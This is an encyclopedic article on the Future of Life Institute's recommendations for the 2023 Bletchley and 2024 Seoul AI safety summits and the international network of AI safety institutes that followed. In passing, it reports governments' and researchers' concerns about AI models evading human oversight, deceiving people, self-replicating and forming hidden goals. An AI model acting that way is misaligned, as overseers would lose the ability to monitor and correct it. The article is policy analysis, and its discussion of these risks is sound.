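# The Future of Life Institute at the AI Seoul Summit, May 2024

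## The Future of Life Institute and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 and 22 May 2024 it took part in the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The British government hosted the first meeting on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes. The long list of demands FLI wrote for Bletchley is the natural baseline for judging its work in Seoul.

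### The organisation and the pause letter

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By the time of the Bletchley summit, Tegmark was president, Aguirre was executive director and Tallinn sat on the board. Mark Brakel was director of policy, and Imane Bello led FLI's work on the summits in the run-up to Seoul.

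FLI's early contribution to AI policy was a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, where researchers drew up the Asilomar AI principles, 23 short statements on how to develop AI safely and for common benefit. FLI became far better known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, listed Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the backers. No company paused, and FLI wrote in its September newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, that the race between the companies had only intensified.

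The letter's fallback was for governments to step in if the companies would not pause quickly. Tegmark and Aguirre reminded the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, of this in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). They also credited the letter with prompting US Senate hearings and a formal reply from the European Parliament, though this is FLI's own estimate of its influence.

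### What the summits and the safety institutes are

States host the summits to discuss the safety and regulation of advanced AI. The host negotiates a joint declaration with the other governments and invites companies, researchers and civil society groups to some of the sessions. Nothing participants agree to there is legally binding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Summits*, a web page on its work around the meetings, describes them as "bi-annual", but only Seoul kept to that schedule, six months after Bletchley. Paris followed in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

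An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, explains the reasoning behind such bodies. While a government waits to learn what a new technology does, the technology spreads and becomes harder to control. A public body with its own technical staff is meant to shorten the wait. Britain's institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and took the name AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. It can test models and publish its findings, but it is not a regulator and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. FLI wanted public authorities to have that power.

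### The September recommendations

FLI published its recommendations on 10 September 2023, addressed to Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. It set three aims for the summit: governments should agree on how severe and urgent the risks are, acknowledge that the problem is global and that parts of it need a unified response, and accept the need for urgent intervention, "including hard law where appropriate".

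FLI then drafted a Declaration on AI Safety for governments to adopt. In its opening clauses, governments would recognise potentially catastrophic risks from accidents, misuse and structural problems, and would agree that advanced AI needs careful regulation, like other dangerous technologies. The operative part would commit them to meet again in six months and every six months after that, to spend more on safety research, and to write national AI safety strategies. The main demands concern what those strategies should contain, and the post-summit roadmap in the same document explains how they would work.

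Potentially dangerous systems would have to undergo an audit by independent third parties before deployment. Auditors would assess whether a system had dangerous capabilities, whether people could control it, and whether it met what FLI called ethical alignment. A system that failed could not legally go on the market. Monitoring would continue after release, and a large enough change in the system's capabilities would trigger a new assessment.

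Governments would also monitor whoever holds large concentrations of computing power. FLI argues that this is practical because training the most capable models takes giant data centres with thousands of advanced chips, and a state can find and count data centres much more easily than it can inspect software. Under the roadmap, governments would first map the large clusters and their supply chains, then require companies to report large training runs, and finally license those runs, so that a developer has to show compliance with safety precautions before it starts. The draft Declaration includes monitoring but not licensing, so FLI was asking governments to sign something milder than the regime it wanted them to build.

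The draft called for restrictions on open-sourcing models that pass set capability thresholds. Modifying a model costs far less than training it, and FLI warned that consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a released model for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens. Under the draft, governments would also adapt liability law to discourage executives from taking excessive risks.

The most ambitious item was a working group to design a new global agency that would identify risks, promote agreed standards and help with enforcement. FLI wanted the blueprint ready for the next summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024, with Britain acting as temporary secretariat. It cited a proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation as one possible design.

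Tegmark and Aguirre mentioned the March letter's call for a pause as history and did not ask the governments to adopt one.

Much of the document is advice on running the event. FLI urged Britain to invite China, to balance companies with independent experts, and to ask companies for their safety plans in advance and share these with other governments. Although FLI campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, it advised leaving them off the agenda because a treaty process was under way elsewhere and too many topics could stall progress on civilian AI. It proposed a session on harms that had already happened, such as those from Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system raised false debts against welfare recipients. Two further sessions would cover catastrophic accidents and misuse, with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio as speakers. FLI deliberately combined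 existing harms with catastrophic risks. In the September newsletter, its staff listed three traps for the organisers: letting technology companies write the rules, turning the summit into the West against China, and talking only about existential threats or only about current ones.

### The Scorecard and the Safety Standards Policy

Seven weeks later, on 30 October, FLI published a second document, *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023). The Scorecard is a table of 17 proposals for governing AI, marked against 12 yes-or-no tests. These include whether a proposal requires third-party audits, requires the developer to prove that the system is safe, and sets numerical limits on risk. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the British government's paper on safety processes for companies each pass five tests. President Biden's executive order, issued the same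 day as the Scorecard, passes six.

FLI's proposal passes eleven of the twelve tests, failing only on compute limits, a fixed ceiling on the computing power an AI system may use. The score is weak evidence of quality, since FLI picked the tests and did the marking, and most of the tests are about whether a rule is binding. The table is more useful for showing where FLI stood among the campaigners. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down large-scale AI development passes all twelve.

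The Safety Standards Policy borrows Anthropic's four AI Safety Levels (ASL) but replaces the company's judgement with a public authority's. A system enters a level when it meets either the capability trigger or the computing trigger, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

| Level | Computing trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
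|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, e.g. a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities, not yet useful to an attacker | Registration with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve a numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
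| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Could enable AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable cognitive work | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

At the top level, ASL-4, a developer would have to prove formally that its model meets specifications that include controllability and "alignment with human values". The UN Security Council would also have to approve the model until an international agency existed to do so. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in a paper that September that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee safe AI of this kind. In 2023 nobody could produce such a proof for a large neural network, so the requirement would have effectively banned such models at ASL-4. Developers of anything above ASL-1 would also be liable for harm their models contribute to, even after a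 leak or an open-source release.

FLI again called for a pause, this time an immediate halt to every system that did not meet the rules while governments were still writing them. In the closing lines, it put this more gently, writing "let's not pause AI" but asking developers to stop training ever-larger models until they meet reasonable standards. The two statements are compatible because the halt would spare most commercial products, though a hurried reader could come away with either one.

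### FLI at the summit and outside it

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes FLI among 46 organisations under academia and civil society. It lists only organisations, not individuals. It also includes 40 companies and industry or investment bodies, so the summit came fairly close to the balance FLI wanted between business and independent voices, at least by number of organisations.

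On the afternoon before the summit, 31 October, FLI staff were also due to speak at a public event in Wilton Hall, just outside the park. The organisers were the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future), and Conjecture, an AI company in London. Their registration page, *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, lists Tegmark, Tallinn and Brakel on the panel. In a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Otto listed Tallinn and Brakel but not Tegmark, and promised a "mystery guest". The guest may have been Tegmark or Ron Roozendaal, a Dutch official who is also named only on the registration page. Both texts are advance publicity, so they show only who was expected to speak.

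On the summit's first day, as delegates argued over whether to put present harms or existential risk first, Tegmark told Bloomberg that the debate was "starting to melt away" (*AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*). He said people worried about loss of control had realised they needed those who warn about immediate harms as allies in getting safety standards in place.

### What Bletchley produced

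Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Its description of the problem is close to the one in FLI's draft. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called many of the risks inherently international, but they did not mention existential risk.

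FLI had wanted governments to declare that advanced AI requires careful regulation, but the signatories agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that might differ from country to country. They encouraged developers to be transparent about their safety plans in a "context-appropriate" way. They would cooperate through existing international forums rather than set up a working group on a new agency. The declaration does not mention mandatory audits, computing power, licensing, open-source release or liability.

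The summit also produced results outside the Declaration. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These were partly what FLI wanted. It had asked companies to share information with the British taskforce that became the institute, but it had also asked for national agencies with enforcement powers, which neither institute had. The governments also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by Bengio, which served FLI's first aim of a common understanding. FLI later cited the resulting International AI Safety Report as an example of what summits can achieve.

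According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a number of countries and the leading companies agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. This was the closest the summit came to an audit, but a company could decline the testing, and a bad result had no legal effect. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, a report for TIME, found the details light. The magazine described the summit as a whole as "limited, but meaningful, progress".

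Participants also discussed FLI's other ideas: putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, presuming models dangerous until their developers prove otherwise, and the risks of open-source release. The British chair recorded these as "more ambitious policies" and left them for the summits in South Korea and France. The summary does not identify who raised them, so FLI cannot claim credit for doing so.

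FLI got more of what it wanted on procedure. China attended the summit, and the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that seven companies published their policies on 27 October, after Donelan requested them in September. The next summit took place in May 2024, the month FLI had suggested, although the signatories at Bletchley had promised only to meet again in 2024. No public evidence shows that FLI's advice caused any of this. In its September newsletter, FLI said that Britain had invited China "as encouraged by FLI", which claims little more than that FLI had asked for the invitation.

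### FLI's own verdict

FLI's newsletters from October to December 2023 contain no assessment of the summit. The issue from the week of the meeting, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, pointed readers to the recommendations but gave more space to a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, which asked the US Congress for a tiered licensing regime. The next issue, *Save the EU AI Act*, mentioned Bletchley only in its list of updates, which pointed to Tegmark's remarks in the Guardian, the Washington Post and Axios. Its lead story covered an attempt by France, Germany and Italy to exempt the most powerful models from the European Union's AI law. The newsletters probably lack an assessment of the summit because binding rules were at stake in Brussels that month but had never been at stake at Bletchley.

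Brakel discussed the summit at more length in the first twelve minutes of FLI's podcast of 17 November, a conversation on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's year-end issue, *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), lists the summit second among the ten things FLI was proudest of, behind the pause letter. In the entry, which covers taking part in "key multi-stakeholder events", FLI wrote that it had been honoured to engage with the summit but did not mention what the governments had agreed there.

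## The recommendations published before Seoul

FLI's statement for Seoul was three pages long, with one page of recommendations, compared with eleven pages for its 2023 Bletchley document. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) made six recommendations and added a "key recommendation" that the AI safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. FLI published the English text on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened. The French version, Bello's *Déclaration à l’approche du sommet de Séoul sur la sécurité de l’IA* (2024), is dated 17 May.

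Bello also said the governments were about to adopt a leaders' declaration, a ministerial statement, and an annex on cooperation in AI safety science, which Bello cited by name. If officials had already settled the titles, a statement published that week can hardly have changed the texts, but FLI may have made the same requests earlier in private. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which the institute wrote for Paris, says that FLI gave the organisers of the past summits information and recommendations.

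### The six recommendations

Governments had already accepted almost everything that two of the six recommendations ask for. One is to prioritise safety research, which in practice means giving researchers money, staff and computing time, though Bello names no sum. The other is "international cooperation to advance AI safety", which governments had promised at Bletchley, and they could fairly cite their attendance at Seoul as an example of it.

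The call for "compatible binding guardrails" is much more demanding. Binding rules need an authority to enforce them, so each country would need its own law on advanced AI. "Compatible" suggests that these laws could differ as long as a company could obey all of them. The European Union had just passed its AI Act, which Bello calls the first comprehensive legal framework for the technology, but most other governments at the summit would have had to start drafting. FLI was asking for these laws at a summit where governments and companies were only going to make promises. Bello does not say what the rules should require.

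The longest recommendation concerns a common scientific understanding of AI. Governments would support further editions of Bengio's International AI Safety Report and leave its authors independent. The safety institutes would look for "synergy" in testing, for instance by dividing the work or running the same tests on the same model. They would share research and good practice through a network, and develop evaluations, data sets and risk thresholds together. A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a company should not develop or deploy a model. Agreeing on thresholds would probably be the hardest part, because governments would have to decide jointly how much risk is too much, which can't be determined by testing alone.

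Bello also asks for "credible external evaluations", meaning tests by people independent of the company that built the model, for advanced systems "developed or used" in each country. Because of the words "or used", a country with no frontier developer of its own would still need somebody to test the foreign models its citizens use, and the foreign companies would have to give the testers access. Finally, Bello recommends that governments work with all stakeholders on common frameworks for developing proposals before the summit in France.

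Bello says the institutes should formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, and that in this way the Seoul and Paris summits could "pave the way for an international agency on AI", which the UN Secretary-General had called for. The statement does not explain how a coordinator would lead to an agency. A plausible reading is that a coordinator would give the institutes a permanent office with a common plan, which governments could later turn into an agency by treaty.

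Cooperating institutes can study risks and work towards standards. The enforcement role that FLI wanted for such an agency in 2023 is harder to achieve through such cooperation, because safety institutes mostly do research and testing. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that only the European Union's AI Office had a regulatory role among the bodies that went on to form the network. Adding a coordinator would not give the other bodies a regulatory role.

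### What changed after Bletchley

The table sets the statement beside the draft Declaration and roadmap that the Future of Life Institute wrote in September 2023.

| Subject | Bletchley, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | "Hard law where appropriate" | "Compatible binding guardrails" | Kept |
| Thresholds | National standards with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Joint creation of risk thresholds | Kept, as scientific cooperation |
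| Outside testing | Mandatory third-party audits before deployment; no release after a failed audit | "Credible external evaluations" | Softened |
| Safety research | More public funding | Priority for research, no mention of funding | Softened |
| Global agency | Working group to write a blueprint by the next summit | Coordinator for the institutes, as a step towards an agency | Softened |
| Computing power | Monitoring of large clusters, then licences for large training runs | Nothing | Absent |
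| Liability | Adapted national liability law | Nothing | Absent |
| Open-source release | Restrictions above capability thresholds | Nothing | Absent |

The biggest loss is in outside testing, where the 2024 wording leaves open whether a company must agree to the evaluation, when it takes place, and what happens to a model that does badly. A government could fill these gaps by writing evaluations into its binding guardrails, but Bello does not connect the two requests.

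FLI had set the Seoul summit as its deadline for a blueprint for the global agency, but the governments had never formed the working group to write one. FLI now asked for something they could do without a treaty.

FLI gave no reason for any of these changes, so explanations are inference. Some of the omissions may come from the shorter format. FLI may also have judged that governments about to sign a finished text would listen only to requests close to it. In what it wrote for Paris nine months later, FLI again asked for independent third-party verification of AI systems, which supports this explanation for audits, but it did not ask again for licensing or liability.

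### FLI's wording and the Seoul Statement of Intent

The annex Bello had named came out on 21 May as the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, attached to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). Bello's version of the title differs by two prepositions.

Much of the wording matches as well. Bello calls safety research "a key element in furthering responsible AI innovation", and in the annex safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". Bello wants governments to leverage, promote and foster common scientific understanding, and the governments use the same three verbs for it. Both texts refer to the "International AI Safety Report", although the interim edition, published on 17 May, was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bello proposes "the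 joint creation of evaluations, data sets and risk thresholds", and the governments write of the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria", adding "where appropriate".

So much overlap is unlikely to be chance. Bello had probably seen a draft of the annex and built the recommendations around it. The annex could instead have borrowed from the recommendations, but no source says so, and Bello presents the annex as something the governments were expected to produce. If Bello did work from a draft, about half of FLI's list, the parts on research, cooperation and scientific understanding, endorsed what the governments already planned.

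Bello's additions reflect what FLI itself wanted: binding guardrails, external evaluations, the coordinator, and "risk thresholds" where the governments wrote "associated criteria". The last difference matters because criteria can be no more than rules for scoring a test, while a risk threshold marks the point at which a developer should stop. None of the four additions appears in the Declaration or its annex. The leaders said they intended to coordinate their efforts, define priorities and report progress, but they made nobody responsible for doing it. FLI's coordinator would have filled that gap, which may be why Bello singled it out.

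The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a European think tank, asked for much more and wanted governments to agree on prohibitions. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) proposed banning "long-term planning agents" until developers can prove them safe. It used the term for systems that carry out complex, multi-step strategies and may form internal goals their makers cannot see. It argued that existing tests could not reliably detect or predict such goals, so safety measures had to come before the technology.

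They also wanted governments to treat any model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more as high-risk and to prohibit its open-source release. Training computation is measurable, and the AI Act already used the same figure for some of its reporting rules. FLI's 2023 Safety Standards Policy had set the compute threshold for its third level ten times higher. The briefing says governments should lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In an accompanying web text, ICFG added that the threshold should rise if models above it prove safe. The remaining requests were two summits a year and a continued focus on catastrophic risk.

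ICFG's proposals are easier to check than FLI's. A government either bans the open-source release of models above 10²⁵ FLOP or it does not, whereas almost any government could say that it supports safety research and cooperation. But the leaders' texts contain no bans or computing thresholds, and they list innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Governments could grant FLI's request for a coordinator without passing a law, and eighteen months later they created a post with that title.

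### The network and its coordinator

The leaders declared in the annex a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The same day the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would help launch the network and host a meeting near San Francisco later in the year, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson counted the agreement to cooperate as a network among the summit's substantive outcomes and credited the Korean and British organisers with securing it.

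In their October 2024 paper for CSIS, Allen and Adamson noted that the Seoul text gave the network no leadership or voting structure, which left the members equal by default and able to act only by consensus or by opting in. They warned that consensus makes collective action difficult, that a single leader may seem unfair and that a rotating one can be ineffectual. They proposed giving more say to the members that contribute most, with the United States aiming to lead. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has a section on a secretariat. FLI had raised the question before either paper, though in far less detail.

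The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, where the American institute became its first chair. NIST's launch announcement lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text but did not join as separate members. The network's 2024 mission statement describes it as a technical forum for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and gives it no regulatory powers.

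The members had already tried testing together. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method can change the results, which supports the case for the joint evaluations that both FLI and the governments had written about in May. FLI seems to have thought that coordination required more than an American chair, because in February 2025 it asked the institutes to create "a coordinating body to define common research programs and standards".

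Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which UKTN interpreted as a sign of its focus on national security in *AI safety institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's third name, adopted in October 2026. The center still evaluates models for national security risks, but its duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An international agency with the enforcement role FLI had in mind would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

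In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become "Network Coordinator". This is very close to the title FLI had asked for, but the announcement does not mention FLI, and no other source credits FLI with the idea. The job is also narrower than the one Bello had described. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, describes the British institute as coordinator "in 2026", which may mean a one-year term, and says its task is to lead the writing of more detailed guidance on good practice.

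The network has since produced some of that guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents. Such guidance is useful for making external evaluations credible, but it does not oblige a company to accept one, and the network's published plans do not include an agency.

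Events in September 2026 showed how much the work depends on access to new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts a Politico report that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It had no legal power to demand the models, even though it was the network's coordinator at the time and the United States was also a member.

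## FLI's appearances in Seoul and its view of the governments' declarations

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, half of which took place online. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak co-chaired a virtual session for leaders on 21 May. According to the official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they would ask a limited number of participants to report on how they were keeping the promises made at Bletchley. Reuters' *Global AI summit in Seoul aims to forge new regulatory agreements* (2024) listed the invited governments as the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia. Those nine and South Korea are the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration.

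Ministers met in person the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Michelle Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, co-chaired the meeting. One session covered safety, including the work of the safety institutes and the interim scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. The other, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs, disinformation and bias. The organisers invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' one.

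The Korean foreign ministry held a separate conference, the AI Global Forum, in the same place on the same day. In *Opening Remarks*, Foreign Minister Cho (2024) called it a "multi-stakeholder platform" and named innovation, safety and inclusivity as its common priorities. CSIS noted that most participants attended both events.

### FLI's place at the summit

The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes FLI among only nine organisations under academia and civil society, compared with 46 at Bletchley. The others include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and Bengio's institute, Mila. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that also attended the Seoul summit, wrote that the organisers had invited ten. The tenth may have dropped out, or Concordia may have counted the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that the official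 list places among the businesses.

An invitation to Seoul was therefore much harder to get than one to Bletchley, and FLI was one of the few campaigning groups to receive one. FLI had asked in 2023 for a balance between business and independent voices, but the balance was worse at Seoul than at Bletchley. The list has 18 companies and industry bodies, twice the number of academic and civil society organisations.

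Max Tegmark and Imane Bello represented FLI at the summit, according to its May 2024 newsletter, *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. They most likely attended the ministers' session, since the programme mentions civil society only there. No public source shows whether either spoke in it.

Concordia left a fuller record, publishing the remarks that its chief executive, Brian Tse, made to ministers during the session on safety. Tse asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning risks the international community may find intolerable, and cited deception and autonomous replication by AI as examples from a recent dialogue among scientists in Beijing. He proposed that an international network test for early warning signs in every country where companies develop frontier AI, including China. If a model crossed a risk threshold, agreed protocols would take effect, such as mandatory safety research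 or human oversight until the model was proven safe. Tse's remarks were more specific than FLI's written request for "risk thresholds" because he described what should happen after a model crosses one.

Tegmark also appeared online at the AI Safety Summit Talks, a free 90-minute event on the evening of 21 May, Seoul time. The Existential Risk Observatory, which had co-organised the event at Wilton Hall before Bletchley, ran the talks, and FLI was not an organiser. Bengio gave the keynote, which covered a paper on AI risk that he, Geoffrey Hinton and others had just published in *Science*, according to The Millennium Project's *AI summit in Korea* (2024). Tegmark and his FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn sat on the panel with Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US and three journalists. The Observatory had announced that Donelan would open the event, but Wood, the moderator, did not name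 her when he thanked the speakers in *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions* (2024).

Wood published 88 questions from the audience but no account of the answers, so his post does not show what Tegmark or Tallinn argued. The question with the most votes was about the role of the United Nations, where FLI hoped to see an international agency. Another person asked a speaker to explain "why you're confident that evaluations are insufficient", so somebody had evidently argued that testing models cannot make them safe enough. Tegmark held that position in 2023, when he called for mathematical proof, but the questioner did not name the speaker, and many of the other questions were for Bengio.

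No public source mentions a side event run by FLI in Seoul. The only in-person event FLI reported hosting that month was one in Brussels on the EU AI Act.

### The leaders' text and the ministers' text

FLI told its newsletter readers that the summit had ended with a declaration signed by 27 states and the European Union. This was the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, and FLI's quotation about "collaborative international approaches" comes from the statement's opening paragraph. FLI did not mention the Seoul Declaration, a separate text that the leaders had agreed the day before. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains both texts in full.

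| | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May | 22 May |
| Signatories | Ten countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| China | Not invited to the session | Took part, did not sign |
| Severe risks | "Broad range of risks", no examples | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight |
| External evaluation | Nothing | Governments have an "increasing role" in promoting it |
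| Risk thresholds | Nothing | Proposals wanted before the summit in France |

The leaders' text is short and general. Its main idea is that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" and that international discussions should cover all of them. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* describes the three priorities as developing a roadmap for AI safety, promoting innovation, and sharing the benefits of AI fairly. The leaders supported safety institutes, asked for compatible national rules, and noted the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They also promised to help close digital divides and to protect human rights and democratic values. The Seoul Declaration does not warn of the potential for catastrophic harm, which governments had recognised at Bletchley.

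The ministers discussed the risks in much more detail. They recognised that AI might help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers did not use the words "existential risk", but a permanent loss of human control would probably have to begin with evasion of this kind.

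The ministers also took up two requests that were missing from the leaders' texts. They recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations", Bello's exact phrase. But they left out Bello's "or used" and limited the evaluations to models developed in their own countries that could pose severe risks, so a country that only imports its AI would not have to act. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the summit in France, but they did not say that a developer must stop at such a threshold.

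Bello's recommendations resemble both the ministers' text and the leaders' annex on safety science, which makes it more likely that Bello had seen drafts. Of the six, only the call for binding guardrails has no counterpart in what the governments adopted that week. The governments also did not adopt FLI's separate key recommendation, the coordinator.

The ministers' text also had wide support. Of the 20 governments on the official participants list, all but China signed, and so did eight countries not on the list, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so its absence from the signatories was a step back for FLI, which had urged Britain in 2023 to include China.

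### Two verdicts from FLI

On 29 May, Bello began a series of posts on X about the summit with "I think it was a success. Why?" The Future of Life Institute reprinted only this opening in its newsletter, without the reasons.

The match between FLI's requests and the governments' texts may have been one of them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) counts the companies' commitments and the international scientific report among the summits' early achievements, and credits the summits' regular schedule and ability to get concrete promises. Bello was one of the paper's 30 authors, so it is only a loose guide to what Bello thought in May 2024.

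Tegmark was much more critical, but of the technology industry rather than the governments' texts. According to FLI's summary of his interview with the Guardian at the summit, he accused large technology companies of drawing attention away from existential risk to delay meaningful regulation. He compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's. He also said policymakers could and should deal with present harms and growing future risks together.

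His tone had changed since Bletchley, where he told Bloomberg that the quarrel between the two camps was starting to melt away. The remarks are compatible, since in 2023 he was talking about campaigners, who could become allies, and in 2024 about companies with a commercial interest in weak rules. Bello's and Tegmark's verdicts are also compatible, because a summit can produce useful texts while companies lobby against laws that would give those texts force.

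Not all of FLI's partners were as pleased as Bello. The same newsletter carried a statement that Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, issued on the day Bello called the summit a success. Robinson chaired The Elders, a group of former world leaders that had written an open letter with FLI in March. She said she was "deeply concerned at the lack of progress" on governing AI globally.

### Did industry change the subject?

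Some of what companies said in Seoul fits Tegmark's description. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Reuters that discussion of regulation had moved since November from doomsday scenarios to "practical concerns", such as the use of AI in medicine and finance. He also wanted rules that would not entrench the largest companies. His remarks show that an executive saw the change Tegmark complained of, but not that companies had caused it or meant to delay regulation.

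The governments had their own reasons for wanting a wider agenda. Yoon said in his opening speech that the summit would expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity, and Cho presented South Korea as a leading producer of AI software and hardware. Civil society also pushed for a wider agenda. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* notes that more than 100 organisations had signed a letter calling Bletchley "a missed opportunity", amid complaints that it had shut out workers and others already affected by AI. In Seoul, the leaders promised to include a wide range of people in these conversations, but the official list of participants has no trade unions.

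Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS found "some merit" in the criticism that the additional topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. They also noted lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage, which they thought normal for what the hosts had billed as a "mini summit". But they judged that the event had kept up the momentum, largely because of the new safety institutes and their network. Their assessment is close to Bello's and gives some support to Tegmark's complaint about the subject matter, but not to his explanation, since they did not attribute the wider agenda to lobbying.

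Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, made nearly the opposite charge at the AI Global Forum. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Scholar Professor Andrew Ng*. He compared AI to an electric motor, which engineers could make safe for every use only by making it very small. Ng also said that some people lobby against open-source software to protect the value of their investments. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, from his education company, DeepLearning.AI, accused some large companies of pushing for safety measures that would hurt open-source developers and smaller rivals. It welcomed most government leaders' apparent lack of interest in "science-fiction risks, such as AI takeover".

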